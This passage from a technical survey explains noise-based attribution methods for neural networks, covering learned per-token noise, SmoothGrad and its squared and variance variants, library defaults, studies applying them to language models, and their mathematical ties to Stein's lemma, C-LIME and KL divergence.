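Ma and colleagues object that the original method never defines how far the hidden state may move, so the allowed change may differ between layers, which makes them harder to compare. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (2020) sets an explicit limit, maximising the entropy of the input while keeping the squared change in the hidden state below a constant. Gaussian noise cannot stay within such a limit on every draw because it occasionally produces very large values.

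Ma and colleagues limit the average change instead. For each layer, they add very small noise, equally strong on every pixel, and measure the squared change in the hidden state per unit of noise variance. They then adjust λ until the learned noise causes a squared change of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ times that value. If the response is linear, this is the effect of noise with σ ≈ 0.012 on every pixel. Allowing a larger change raises the scores, but the discarded information still increases from layer to layer.

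Even with a clear limit, the score does not strictly measure lost information. An invertible network loses no information, since one can reconstruct its input exactly from its hidden states. But it can still shrink the effect of unimportant pixels, which then tolerate more noise and count as discarded. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this as a failure case.

### Information used and contribution to the output

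Guan and colleagues describe their score as the confidence with which the network uses a word, not as the word's contribution to the output. The two differ when the model stores a word precisely but the word doesn't affect the output.

An important token can also tolerate a lot of noise where the output is flat, as in the one-variable function used earlier to show the limits of gradients. For example, a word can be the reason for a classifier's decision and still tolerate a lot of noise because it puts the input far from the decision boundary.

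*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), a study of the language model Llama 3.2-1B, defines information so that a word the model stores but does not use carries none. A word counts as carrying information only if it has a non-negligible influence on the output, compared with a blank control. The study averages this influence over 150 queries.

### DeepNLPVis

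Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, use the learned noise to measure how much each word contributes to a prediction. Their visualization tool, DeepNLPVis, adds noise at the learned scale to a word's hidden state in a given layer and records the average change in the prediction score, divided by the score's standard deviation. If the noise lowers the score for a class, the word counts as evidence for that class. For short texts, the tool treats changes between −0.02 and 0.02 as irrelevant.

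DeepNLPVis also estimates how much information each word's hidden state contains about the other words. It groups neighbouring words with similar profiles into phrases and draws links between distant words, such as "n't" and "good" in "wasn't a good movie".

The contribution score understates the effect of influential words because they tolerate less noise, so the tool tests them with less. If the response were linear and the noise scales were learned on the prediction score itself, every word would cause the same average squared change. Noiser likewise did worse when each token received noise at its own limit. The contribution score also averages signed changes, so rises and falls can cancel.

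Li and colleagues evaluate the tool through case studies and interviews with five experts. In one case, an expert studying SST-2 noticed that BERT treated "dvd" as strongly negative. The word appeared in 39 negative and 14 positive training sentences, so the model had probably learned an accidental association. The expert removed "dvd" and one other word from the training data, corrected two labels and retrained the model, which then correctly classified eight sentences it had previously gotten wrong.

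Next, the expert added a small trainable module to the last four layers, and accuracy rose from 93.23% to 93.92%. The paper reports this as test accuracy, but the figures match 813 and 819 correct answers out of the 872 validation sentences and no whole number out of the 1,821 test sentences. The gain is therefore probably six more correct answers. The paper doesn't compare this result with a module added without the tool's help, so the case shows that DeepNLPVis can reveal a suspicious word, but not that it improves accuracy.

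### Generative language models

Later work has mostly applied learned noise to image classifiers. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022) uses the same entropy formula to study distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. For text, the notes page *interpret text* describes a software package of the same name, whose implementation of Guan and colleagues' method accepts only BERT.

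No published work appears to apply learned per-token noise to a large generative model. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 does not learn the noise scales. Noiser applies one noise scale to every token of a prompt, and *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* uses the same fixed σ for the question and the answer.

The amount of computation may be one reason. A single optimisation covers all tokens, but only for one prompt and one layer, and every step needs a forward and a backward pass. At 100 steps per layer, a model with 32 layers would need 3,200 of each for one prompt. Studying only the last hidden state would reduce this to 100 of each. Occlusion on a ten-token prompt takes 11 forward passes.

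## SmoothGrad: averaging gradients over noisy inputs

SmoothGrad computes the gradient of the output at several noisy copies of the input and averages the results. It uses a single noise scale σ, fixed in advance rather than learned. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) developed it for image classifiers in *SmoothGrad*, and researchers later applied it to text.

### Gradients that change between identical-looking images

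The gradient of an image classifier has one slope for each colour value of each pixel. A sensitivity map shows these slopes as a picture, with brighter pixels for larger slopes. For a photograph of a gazelle, the map highlights roughly the right area, but it is speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background.

Smilkov and colleagues thought the speckles probably appear because the slopes fluctuate sharply when the input changes slightly, though they allowed that the network might really rely on scattered pixels. To show this fluctuation, they moved an image in small steps towards a copy with slight Gaussian noise (σ = 0.01) and tracked the slopes for one pixel. The first and last images looked the same to a person, and the model classified every image in the sequence correctly. Yet the slopes for the pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably, even relative to the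 largest slope in the image.

One cause is the ReLU, a function inside many image networks that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. It gives the network's output many small kinks where the slope jumps.

The slope at a single point can be steeply negative even when a function rises overall. For example, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of the line y = x, but its slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), varies between −9 and 11. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise in x with σ = 0.01 gives 1 to many decimal places.

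### The formula

SmoothGrad is this average, estimated from n noise draws:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ ∇f(x + εⱼ), with εⱼ ~ N(0, σ²I)

Each draw takes one forward and one backward pass. With enough draws, the averaged gradient approaches the gradient of the smoothed function, which is the average of f over Gaussian noise around each input, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. This result also links SmoothGrad to output changes under noise.

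Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial* *Derivative*, dispute that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. They expand the formula as a Taylor series:

SmoothGrad(x) ≈ ∇f(x) + (σ²/2) ∇(Δf)(x) + …

Here Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f with respect to each coordinate, and the later terms contain higher-order derivatives. Because no term in the series corresponds to smoothing, they conclude that SmoothGrad adds higher-order derivatives to the gradient rather than smoothing it.

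The expansion is correct for smooth functions, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the added terms produce the smoothing. In the example above, the slope at x = 0 is 11. With σ = 0.001, the next terms are −5, 1.25 and −0.21, and the whole series adds up to 7.07, the average slope under that noise. The series fails for the logits of a pure ReLU network. There, SmoothGrad differs from the plain gradient whenever the noise carries the input across a kink, but the series gives the same value for both because the logits' second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

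### The original evidence

Smilkov and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and on a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. They expressed σ as a share of the pixel range, the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values. On the photographs, noise of 10% to 20% gave the best balance between keeping the map clean and following the structure of the image, though the ideal level varied from image to image. More draws made the maps smoother, but there was little visible change beyond 50.

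They also inspected a random sample of 200 images by eye. SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those of plain gradients and integrated gradients, with highlights that stayed on the object. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. For images with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they subtracted one class's map from the other's, and SmoothGrad appeared to separate the objects best.

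Smoothing also improved the maps from integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Training the network on noisy images made its maps cleaner too, and combining noisy training with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps.

Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that noisy maps come from noisy gradients. They acknowledged that SmoothGrad might sharpen maps for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. Their evidence also concerns plausibility (how sensible the maps look) rather than faithfulness (how well they reflect what the classifier uses), since a map confined to the gazelle would look better even if the classifier relied partly on the surrounding grass.

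### From pixels to tokens

For a language model, the noise goes on the input embeddings:

1. Choose the target output f, for example the logit of "basketball", and look up the embedding of every token in the prompt.
2. Draw a separate noise vector for each token and add it to that token's embedding, so that all embeddings are noisy at once.
3. Run the model forward to compute f, then backward to get the gradient of f with respect to each noisy embedding.
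4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are n gradients for each token, and average them coordinate by coordinate.
5. Reduce each token's average gradient to one number.

With ten draws, SmoothGrad takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes for a prompt of any length, while adding noise to one token at a time takes 101 forward passes for a ten-token prompt. SmoothGrad also averages the slope for "James" over prompts in which "LeBron" and "sport" are noisy too, while the one-token procedure leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged.

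Parts of SmoothGrad's original justification don't carry over to text. Pixels have a fixed range but embeddings don't, so setting the noise level to 10% to 20% of the range has no obvious equivalent. A row of token scores also has no visible speckle to judge the result by. Many current language models use smooth functions in place of the ReLU, so their gradients don't jump at kinks, though they can still change quickly between nearby embeddings.

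### One number per token

Step 5 can change which token comes out on top. Suppose that embeddings have only two coordinates and that two noise draws give these gradients:

| Token | First draw | Second draw | Average gradient | Length of the average | Average of the lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "James" | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| "the" | (3, 0) | (−3, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 3.08 |

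"James" ranks first if we average the gradients and then take the length, but "the" ranks first if we take the lengths before averaging. The gradients for "the" are long but point in nearly opposite directions, so they mostly cancel when averaged. SmoothGrad relies on this cancellation to remove fluctuations, and taking the lengths first prevents it. For example, the function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) has an average slope of 1 under noise with σ = 0.01, but its average absolute slope is about 6.4.

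The sign of the dot product between a token's average gradient and its embedding shows whether the token supports the output or works against it. The gradient's length can't show this because it is never negative. If the embedding of "James" is (0.5, 1) and that of "the" is (1, −0.4), the scores are 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2. This is gradient × input, using the gradient of the smoothed function instead of the original function's gradient.

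The order of operations also matters for the dot product. One can multiply the average gradient by the clean embedding, or multiply each gradient by its own noisy embedding and then average. For f(x) = x² at x = 1 with σ = 1, the first method gives 2 and the second gives 4. They differ because the slope 2(x + ε) increases with the noise ε, so the second method multiplies larger slopes by larger inputs. Captum uses the second method when a user combines its noise function with gradient × input.

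### Why averaging absolute slopes is different

Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with absolute values inside the average. They point out that this version, unlike the signed average, is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

The reason is that averages of absolute slopes can violate a rule that gradients of smooth functions obey. If a smooth function depends on two inputs a and b, its slope in a changes with b at the same rate as its slope in b changes with a, because both rates are the same second derivative.

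The function f = ab has slope b in a and slope a in b. Under noise, the average absolute slopes are h(b) and h(a), where h(t) is the average of |t + ε|. If these averages were the slopes of some function, its mixed second derivatives would have to be equal, so h(b) would change with b at the same rate as h(a) changes with a. At a = 3σ, b = 0, the first rate is 0, because h has its minimum at zero, and the second is about 1, so no function has these averages as its slopes.

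The absolute version measures how steep f typically is near the input, whether f rises or falls. A high score may therefore come entirely from fluctuations that SmoothGrad was meant to remove.

### SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad

Two variants keep the noisy gradients but combine them differently. Write gⱼ for the slope with respect to one coordinate in the j-th noise draw. SmoothGrad-Squared is the mean of the squared slopes, and VarGrad is their variance:

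SmoothGrad-Squared = (1/n) Σⱼ gⱼ²

VarGrad = (1/n) Σⱼ gⱼ² − ((1/n) Σⱼ gⱼ)²

The last term is the square of SmoothGrad, so SmoothGrad-Squared equals SmoothGrad² plus VarGrad. Adding up the coordinates of each token in the earlier example gives:

| Token | Squared length of SmoothGrad | VarGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James" | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| "the" | 0.25 | 9.25 | 9.5 |

SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, so it discards their sign and adds their variance to the square of their mean. It ranks "The" above "James" almost entirely because the gradient for "The" varies so much across the noisy inputs.

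*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines VarGrad as the variance counterpart of SmoothGrad. VarGrad ignores the part of the gradient that is the same for every noisy input. If the output were 3 times one coordinate of an embedding, the slope would be 3 in every draw and VarGrad would be zero, however much that coordinate contributed. This is why Seo and colleagues describe VarGrad as independent of the gradient. For small noise, the VarGrad of a coordinate is approximately σ² times the sum of the squared entries in its row of the Hessian, so it measures curvature.

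Curvature can be informative when words interact. If "not" reverses the effect of "good", the slope for "good" depends on the embedding of "not" and varies when noise is added to that embedding. VarGrad would measure this variation, but a high VarGrad score doesn't show that removing the word would lower the output.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) note in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the two variants give the same scores when the average gradient is zero, which was roughly true for many of their images. They retrained image classifiers after removing the highest-scoring pixels, and both variants did far better than SmoothGrad in these tests.

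They also point out that SmoothGrad-Squared does not appear in the original SmoothGrad paper, although the published code used it by default. Anyone who ran that code with its default setting therefore computed a different quantity from the one in the paper.

The name SmoothGrad-Squared is ambiguous. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines it as the square of the averaged gradient, but it can also mean the average of the squared gradients. For the first coordinate of "the", with slopes of 3 and −3, the first definition gives 0 and the second gives 9. Squaring after averaging removes the sign from SmoothGrad but doesn't change the ranking by absolute value.

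Definitions of VarGrad also differ in whether they divide by n or n − 1, though this matters less. The *VarGrad* page in the documentation for Xplique, another explanation library, uses n − 1. With five draws, this makes every score 25% larger than dividing by n would, but the ranking stays the same.

### Software

In Captum, a wrapper called NoiseTunnel adds Gaussian noise to the input, applies any attribution method the user chooses, and returns the mean, mean square or variance of the scores. For text, the user has to pass in embeddings rather than token IDs, because adding 0.3 to an ID would be meaningless.

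*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a library for language models on the Hugging Face platform. The library includes SmoothGrad, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared (named SquareGrad in the library). By default, it explains logits, multiplies gradients by the input and combines token scores into word scores.

InterpretDL, a library for the PaddlePaddle framework, has separate versions of SmoothGrad for images and text. The text version averages the signed gradients and returns a vector for each token, so the user has to do step 5. By default, it explains the probability. Using the log-probability instead could rank the tokens differently, as with integrated gradients.

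The default settings vary widely. The table also includes the image library from PAIR, a research group at Google, whose method goes back to the original SmoothGrad work:

| Software | Noise setting | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, images | 15% of the input range | 25 |
| InterpretDL, images | 10% of the input range | 50 |
| InterpretDL, text | 0.1 | 50 |
| Captum, any input | σ = 1.0 | 5 |
| Interpreto, text | σ = 0.1 | 10 |

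The example on Interpreto's *Smoothgrad* page uses 50 draws of noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.01. Interpreto's default is σ = 0.1, and Captum's is σ = 1. Captum's default is a poor starting point for many language models, because with so much noise the average describes the model's behaviour far from the actual prompt. In the experiments with Noiser, noise at σ = 1 probably erased most of what an embedding encodes.

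### Two studies of language models

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) use SmoothGrad to check results from another method. They study five language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, whose hidden states can help predict the brain activity of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They ask whether the same words matter for predicting brain activity and for predicting the next word.

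Their main analysis uses integrated gradients with 20 steps between the zero embedding and the real one. For the check, they average integrated gradients, rather than plain gradients, over five noisy inputs, with five steps for each. They use Captum but don't report the noise scale σ, which was 1.0 if they kept the default.

With smoothing, integrated gradients scores add up to the average output over the noisy inputs minus the baseline output, instead of the output on the clean input minus the baseline output.

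SmoothGrad reproduced the main finding that the most important words for the two tasks overlapped little and that predicting brain activity drew on a wider range of the text. In Llama 3.2-1B, the importance of words for predicting brain activity rose and fell with their distance from the end of the text with integrated gradients, but not with SmoothGrad, which gave similar results for all the models.

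The noise may have removed an artefact or blurred a real difference between the models. The pattern was also absent from a second dataset, even without smoothing, which suggests that it depended on the text. But the smoothing check also cut the number of integration steps from 20 to 5, so the noise may not be why the pattern disappeared.

*GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses attributions to change a model's behaviour. Its method, GrAInS, scores each token by its effect on the difference between the log-probabilities of a preferred and an undesirable answer. It masks the three tokens with the highest positive scores and, separately, the three with the most negative scores, and records how the hidden states change. It uses 50 such examples to build a steering vector for each layer, then adds these vectors to the hidden states when the model answers new questions.

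They compared attribution methods by the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after steering:

| Tokens chosen by | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15% | 48.10% | 68.00% | 50.08% |
| Random choice | 38.47% | 52.66% | 67.29% | 52.81% |
| Plain gradient | 41.68% | 55.28% | 69.12% | 55.36% |
| SmoothGrad | 45.06% | 58.32% | 71.13% | 58.17% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.37% | 60.94% | 70.94% | 59.75% |

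TruthfulQA tests whether answers are truthful, Toxigen concerns toxic language, and FaithEval tests whether the model sticks to a given context. SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient on all three, by 2.8 percentage points on average. Integrated gradients did better than SmoothGrad on TruthfulQA and Toxigen, and slightly worse on FaithEval. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients are the most reliable of the methods they tried.

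The comparison supports SmoothGrad over a single gradient, but it is weak evidence on how SmoothGrad compares with integrated gradients. The paper reports neither the noise scale nor the number of draws for SmoothGrad, so a different σ might close or widen the 1.6-point gap. It also gives no margins of error for these results. Accuracy after steering is an indirect measure of attribution quality, since even randomly chosen tokens raised the average by 2.7 points.

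How each token's vector is reduced to one number could also matter. GrAInS needs signed scores, and for integrated gradients it gets them by adding up the coordinates of each token's attribution vector. That works because integrated gradients already multiply the gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. If the comparison added up the coordinates of SmoothGrad's average gradient, the score would be the slope in the direction that raises every coordinate equally, which has no special meaning for a token. A dot product between the average gradient and the token's embedding would have been a fairer match.

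## How output changes under noise relate to SmoothGrad

Each noisy run of a model yields a pair: the noise vector that went in and the output change that came out. What the runs measure depends on how one averages these pairs. Suppose that a token's embedding is a single number and that noise ε on it changes the target output by 2ε + ε². Four draws then give:

| Noise ε | Output change | Change squared | ε × change |
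|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.044 | 0.021 |
| −0.1 | −0.19 | 0.036 | 0.019 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.194 | 0.088 |
| −0.2 | −0.36 | 0.130 | 0.072 |
| Average | 0.025 | 0.101 | 0.050 |

The slope at the original input is 2, but the average output change is 0.025 and would be the same if the slope were 5. The mean output drop is this average with its sign reversed. The average squared change does depend on the slope. It is close to the squared slope times the average squared noise, 4 × 0.025 = 0.1. Dividing the average product of the noise and the output change by the average squared noise gives 0.050 / 0.025 = 2, which is the slope, including its sign. SmoothGrad estimates this ratio.

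### The mean change and the mean squared change

For small noise on token i, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the output change as

f(x with xᵢ + ε in place of xᵢ) − f(x) ≈ gᵢ · ε + ½ εᵀHᵢᵢε

Here gᵢ is the gradient with respect to the token's embedding, and Hᵢᵢ is the block of the Hessian containing the second derivatives for pairs of that embedding's coordinates.

The first term averages to zero because the noise is as likely to point one way as the other. The second is a sum of products εⱼεₖ, each multiplied by half a second derivative. For two different coordinates the product averages to zero, and for a coordinate with itself it averages to σ². Only the diagonal of the block remains, and the sum of the diagonal is its trace:

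mean output change ≈ ½σ² tr(Hᵢᵢ)

A token therefore scores zero where f is steep but linear, however much the output depends on it. At a peak of f, noise in any direction lowers the output, so the token's output drop is positive.

Squaring the change before averaging prevents the gradient from cancelling:

mean squared output change ≈ σ²‖gᵢ‖²

The next terms are proportional to σ⁴, so for small noise the root-mean-square change is σ times the length of the plain gradient. Ranking tokens by either quantity gives the same order.

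With a finite number of draws, the gradient term cancels only partly from the mean change. After n draws, the remainder has a standard deviation of about σ‖gᵢ‖/√n, which can easily exceed the curvature term. The mean drop over a few draws is then mostly the gradient norm times a random number, which may be positive or negative.

The expansion also assumes that f has no kinks close to the input. For max(0, x) at x = 0, the mean change is about 0.4σ, so it is proportional to σ rather than σ². *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the Hessian of a ReLU network does not capture such kinks.

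An exact version avoids this problem by using the smoothed function f_σ, the average of f over the noise. The mean output change is f_σ(x) − f(x). The rate at which f_σ changes with the noise variance σ² is half the sum of its second derivatives. This is the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads. Brown, DasGupta and colleagues show that an identity based on the heat equation is essentially equivalent to Stein's identity, which connects output changes to SmoothGrad.

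### Curvature from the softmax

When the target is a probability, some of its curvature comes from the softmax and would be there even if the rest of the model were linear. Suppose that "basketball" and "football" are the only candidates and that the difference between their logits is linear in the embedding of token i, with gradient gᵢ. If "basketball" has probability p, its mean change is

½σ² · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) · ‖gᵢ‖²

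At p = 0.8, the mean change in probability is −0.048σ²‖gᵢ‖². Noise lowers the probability on average, most of all for the tokens with the largest gradients, so the mean drop ranks tokens sensibly. At p = 0.5, every token scores zero. At p = 0.2, noise raises the probability on average, so the tokens with the largest gradients get the most negative scores.

Noiser's score is a mean drop in probability, so the same reversal could affect it for small noise whenever the most likely token has a probability below one half. The log-probability avoids this in the two-candidate case, because its mean drop is ½σ² p(1 − p)‖gᵢ‖², which is never negative. In a real model, the curvature of the logits adds a term to the mean drop for either target, and that term can be positive or negative.

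### Recovering SmoothGrad from output changes

Multiplying each output change by its noise vector keeps the information about direction that the plain average loses. The result equals SmoothGrad in expectation for noise of any size. This equality is known as Stein's lemma and follows from integration by parts. *Time-Reversible Bridges of Data with Machine Learning* (2024) gives the proof for one dimension.

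The density of the noise is q(ε) = exp(−ε²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)). Its derivative is q′(ε) = −(ε/σ²) q(ε), so one can replace ε q(ε) with −σ² q′(ε):

E[ε f(x + ε)] = ∫ ε f(x + ε) q(ε) dε

= −σ² ∫ f(x + ε) q′(ε) dε

= −σ² [f(x + ε) q(ε)] + σ² ∫ f′(x + ε) q(ε) dε

= σ² E[f′(x + ε)]

The square bracket means the value at +∞ minus the value at −∞. It is zero if the density falls to zero faster than f grows. For an embedding with many coordinates, the same steps apply to each coordinate. *Integration by Parts on Rd and Stein’s Identity* (Liu, 2026) treats the whole space as the limit of a growing region whose boundary contributes nothing in the limit.

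Since ε averages to zero, ε f(x) does too, and one can subtract the clean output:

E[ε · (f(x + ε) − f(x))] / σ² = E[∇f(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad estimates the right side. Subtracting f(x) doesn't change the expectation, but it removes a large random error from the estimate. With f(x) = 0.8, σ = 0.1 and ten draws, skipping the subtraction would add an error with a standard deviation of about 2.5 to every coordinate.

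Torop and colleagues note that the left side requires only forward passes, while the right side requires backpropagation. Someone who can alter a model's embeddings but cannot compute its gradients can therefore estimate SmoothGrad. The signed token score, SmoothGrad's dot product with the embedding, is even simpler to compute. It is the average of the output change times ε · xᵢ, divided by σ². The score is positive if the output tends to rise when the noise points along the embedding.

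### Which gradient it is

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, prove that applying SmoothGrad to f gives the ordinary gradient of f_σ. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) derives the output-based formula directly from f_σ. Since f_σ(x) is the integral of f(z) q(z − x) over all z, x appears only in the noise density q. Differentiating q with respect to x multiplies it by (z − x)/σ², the noise divided by its variance. The derivation never differentiates f and only requires the average of f² under the noise to be finite.

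The estimate is unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed function but biased for the gradient of the original function (*The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, 2024).

The two sides of the identity are no longer equal when f has jumps. Let the target be 1 if the model's top prediction is "basketball" and 0 otherwise. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so SmoothGrad is zero for every token. But noise near the boundary between two predictions does change the output, so the output-based formula gives a nonzero value there. In one dimension, this value is about 0.4/σ at the boundary. *Hessian Estimation via Stein's Identity in Black-Box Problems* (2021) also relies on f_σ being infinitely differentiable even where f is not continuous.

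Torop and colleagues require only that the gradient exists almost everywhere and that its absolute value has a finite average. These conditions are too weak, because the 0-or-1 target meets both and the lemma still fails for it. The function must also be absolutely continuous along straight lines, which means that integrating its slope along a line gives its change along that line. The logits and probabilities of ordinary neural networks satisfy this, with or without ReLUs.

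The factor ε/σ² is specific to Gaussian noise. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) show in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* that averaged gradients also converge for other noise distributions, each to the gradient of a differently smoothed function. For example, with uniform noise between −r and r, the average slope equals (f(x + r) − f(x − r)) / (2r). Averaging the products of uniform noise and output change instead gives a weighted average of the slopes, with the most weight on slopes near x.

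### Fitting a line to the noisy outputs

In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove that C-LIME, a simplified version of LIME, agrees with SmoothGrad in expectation, even though LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for altered inputs and SmoothGrad averages gradients.

C-LIME draws inputs a from a Gaussian centred on x with covariance matrix Σ, then finds the weights w and intercept b that minimise the average of (f(a) − w · a − b)². Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

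b = E[f(a)] − w · x

Substituting this into the condition for w gives Σw = cov(a, f(a)), where each entry of the vector on the right is the covariance of one input coordinate with the output. Stein's lemma turns the same covariance into Σ times the average gradient. This gives their Theorem 1:

SmoothGrad = C-LIME = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

With equal, independent noise on all coordinates, each weight is the covariance of that coordinate with the output, divided by σ². The theorem requires SmoothGrad and C-LIME to use the same Gaussian noise. Unlike ordinary LIME, C-LIME doesn't divide features into bins, give nearby samples more weight or penalise complex explanations. Versions of LIME for text usually delete words instead of adding Gaussian noise, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

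Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but it needs the continuity condition from Stein's lemma. For a decision tree, whose output jumps between constant values, SmoothGrad is zero while C-LIME generally is not.

Adding a penalty of λ times the squared length of w changes the fitted w to (Σ + λI)⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)). If the noise is independent across coordinates with the same variance σ², every weight is multiplied by σ²/(σ² + λ), so the ranking stays the same. With σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, each weight is half as large.

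Agarwal and colleagues compared the two methods on small neural networks trained on simulated data, company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions. With σ = 1, the explanations were nearly identical after about 100 draws. A bankruptcy classifier with 86% accuracy needed more draws to reach this agreement than one with 96%. The largest of the three problems had 15 input features, whereas a single token embedding can have 4,096 coordinates. An unpenalised linear fit to that many coordinates needs at least 4,097 draws to have a unique solution. SmoothGrad and the ε-weighted average give a rough estimate from the first draw.

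Because the methods agree, a property of one also holds for the other. Agarwal and colleagues use this to show that both give similar explanations for nearby inputs. According to their bound, the explanation changes by at most M/(2σ) times the distance between the inputs, where M is the length of the longest gradient. The factor of 1/2 is too small. For f(x) = |x|, M is 1, so the bound gives a maximum rate of 0.5/σ, but the average slope at x = 0 changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ. The bound's dependence on σ is correct, though, so doubling the noise scale halves the largest possible rate of change.

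### Why a mean drop is not SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad is the slope of the fitted line, while the mean drop in probability is how far the line passes below f(x) at the original input x. The line's height at x is w · x + b = E[f(a)], the average noisy output. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't imply that the mean drop equals SmoothGrad. Agarwal and colleagues are interested only in the weights, so they leave the intercept, and therefore the mean drop, out of the explanation.

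In the four-draw example, the fitted line has a slope of 2 and passes 0.025 above the clean output. The slope and this offset can change independently.

The line also connects SmoothGrad to the mean squared change. The outputs vary partly along the line and partly around it, and the part along the line has a variance of σ² times the squared length of SmoothGrad. The total variance of the output cannot be less than this. By a standard result, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, it also cannot be more than σ² times the average squared length of the noisy gradients, which is SmoothGrad-Squared added up over the token's coordinates:

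σ²‖E[∇f]‖² ≤ variance of the output ≤ σ² E[‖∇f‖²]

If f is linear, all three are equal. A wide gap between the first two means that SmoothGrad captures little of what the noise does to the output.

### Three tokens, four rankings

The function f = 2a + b² + 0.3 sin(10c) shows how far the scores can diverge. Let a, b and c be the embeddings of three tokens, each a single number equal to zero, and add noise with σ = 0.1 to one of them at a time:

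| Token | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Mean change | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.200 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.017 |
| c | 3 | 1.82 | 0 | 0.197 |

The row for a is simple because f is linear in a. For b, the change is ε², which has a mean of σ² = 0.01 and a root mean square of √3 · σ². For c, the slope is 3 cos(10ε). Since 10ε has a standard deviation of 1, the cosine averages e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61 and the slope averages 1.82. The changes in output are 0.3 sin(10ε), which average to zero because sine is an odd function and the noise is symmetric around zero.

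The plain gradient ranks c first, while SmoothGrad ranks a first. Root-mean-square change gives a and c nearly equal scores. The mean change is zero for a and c and nonzero only for b, the only token with zero slope. Measured as an output drop, b's score is −0.01, so ranking tokens by largest drop would put b last, below a and c.

The small-noise formula predicts a root-mean-square change of σ × 3 = 0.3 for c, which is 50% more than the true value. The sine bends well within the range of the noise, so its slope at zero overstates how far the output moves. The fitted line accounts for 85% of the variance in the output for c, all of it for a, and none for b.

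All the columns are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient describes the effect of an infinitely small change to a token, while SmoothGrad describes the average trend within the range of the noise. The root-mean-square change gives the typical size of the effect, whatever its direction. The mean change shows whether the output for the clean prompt is above or below the average output under noise. The order of a and c can differ at other noise scales.

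### Changes in the whole output distribution

Like the Hellinger distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens with and without noise:

KL(p‖p′) = Σᵥ pᵥ (log pᵥ − log p′ᵥ)

Each bracket is the drop in one possible next token's log-probability. The expected KL divergence is therefore the average of the mean output drops for every possible next token, weighted by the tokens' original probabilities.

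A single mean drop depends on the model's curvature. In this weighted average, the curvature cancels. The mean drop for next token v is about −½σ² times the trace of the Hessian of log pᵥ, and that Hessian is

∇² log pᵥ = ∇²pᵥ / pᵥ − (∇ log pᵥ)(∇ log pᵥ)ᵀ

Multiplying by pᵥ and adding up over all next tokens turns the first part into the second derivative of Σᵥ pᵥ. This is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Only products of gradients remain, and their weighted sum is the Fisher information matrix Fᵢ for token i:

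expected KL ≈ ½σ² tr(Fᵢ), with tr(Fᵢ) = Σᵥ pᵥ ‖∇ᵢ log pᵥ‖²

The trace is the squared length of the log-probability gradient, averaged over the possible next tokens. Suppose again that "basketball" and "football" are the only candidates, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and that the gradient of their logit difference has length 2. The squared gradient lengths are then 0.16 for "basketball" and 2.56 for "football", and the trace is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 2.56 = 0.64. With σ = 0.1, the expected KL divergence is 0.0032. For small noise, the expected squared Hellinger distance is about a quarter of this, so it ranks the input tokens in the same order.

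Averaging gradients of the KL divergence from the original prediction would not work. The divergence is zero without noise and positive with it, so its gradient at the clean prompt is zero. At a noisy prompt, the gradient is about Fᵢε, which also averages to zero. SmoothGrad requires a target whose gradient at the clean prompt is generally not zero, such as a logit or a log-probability.

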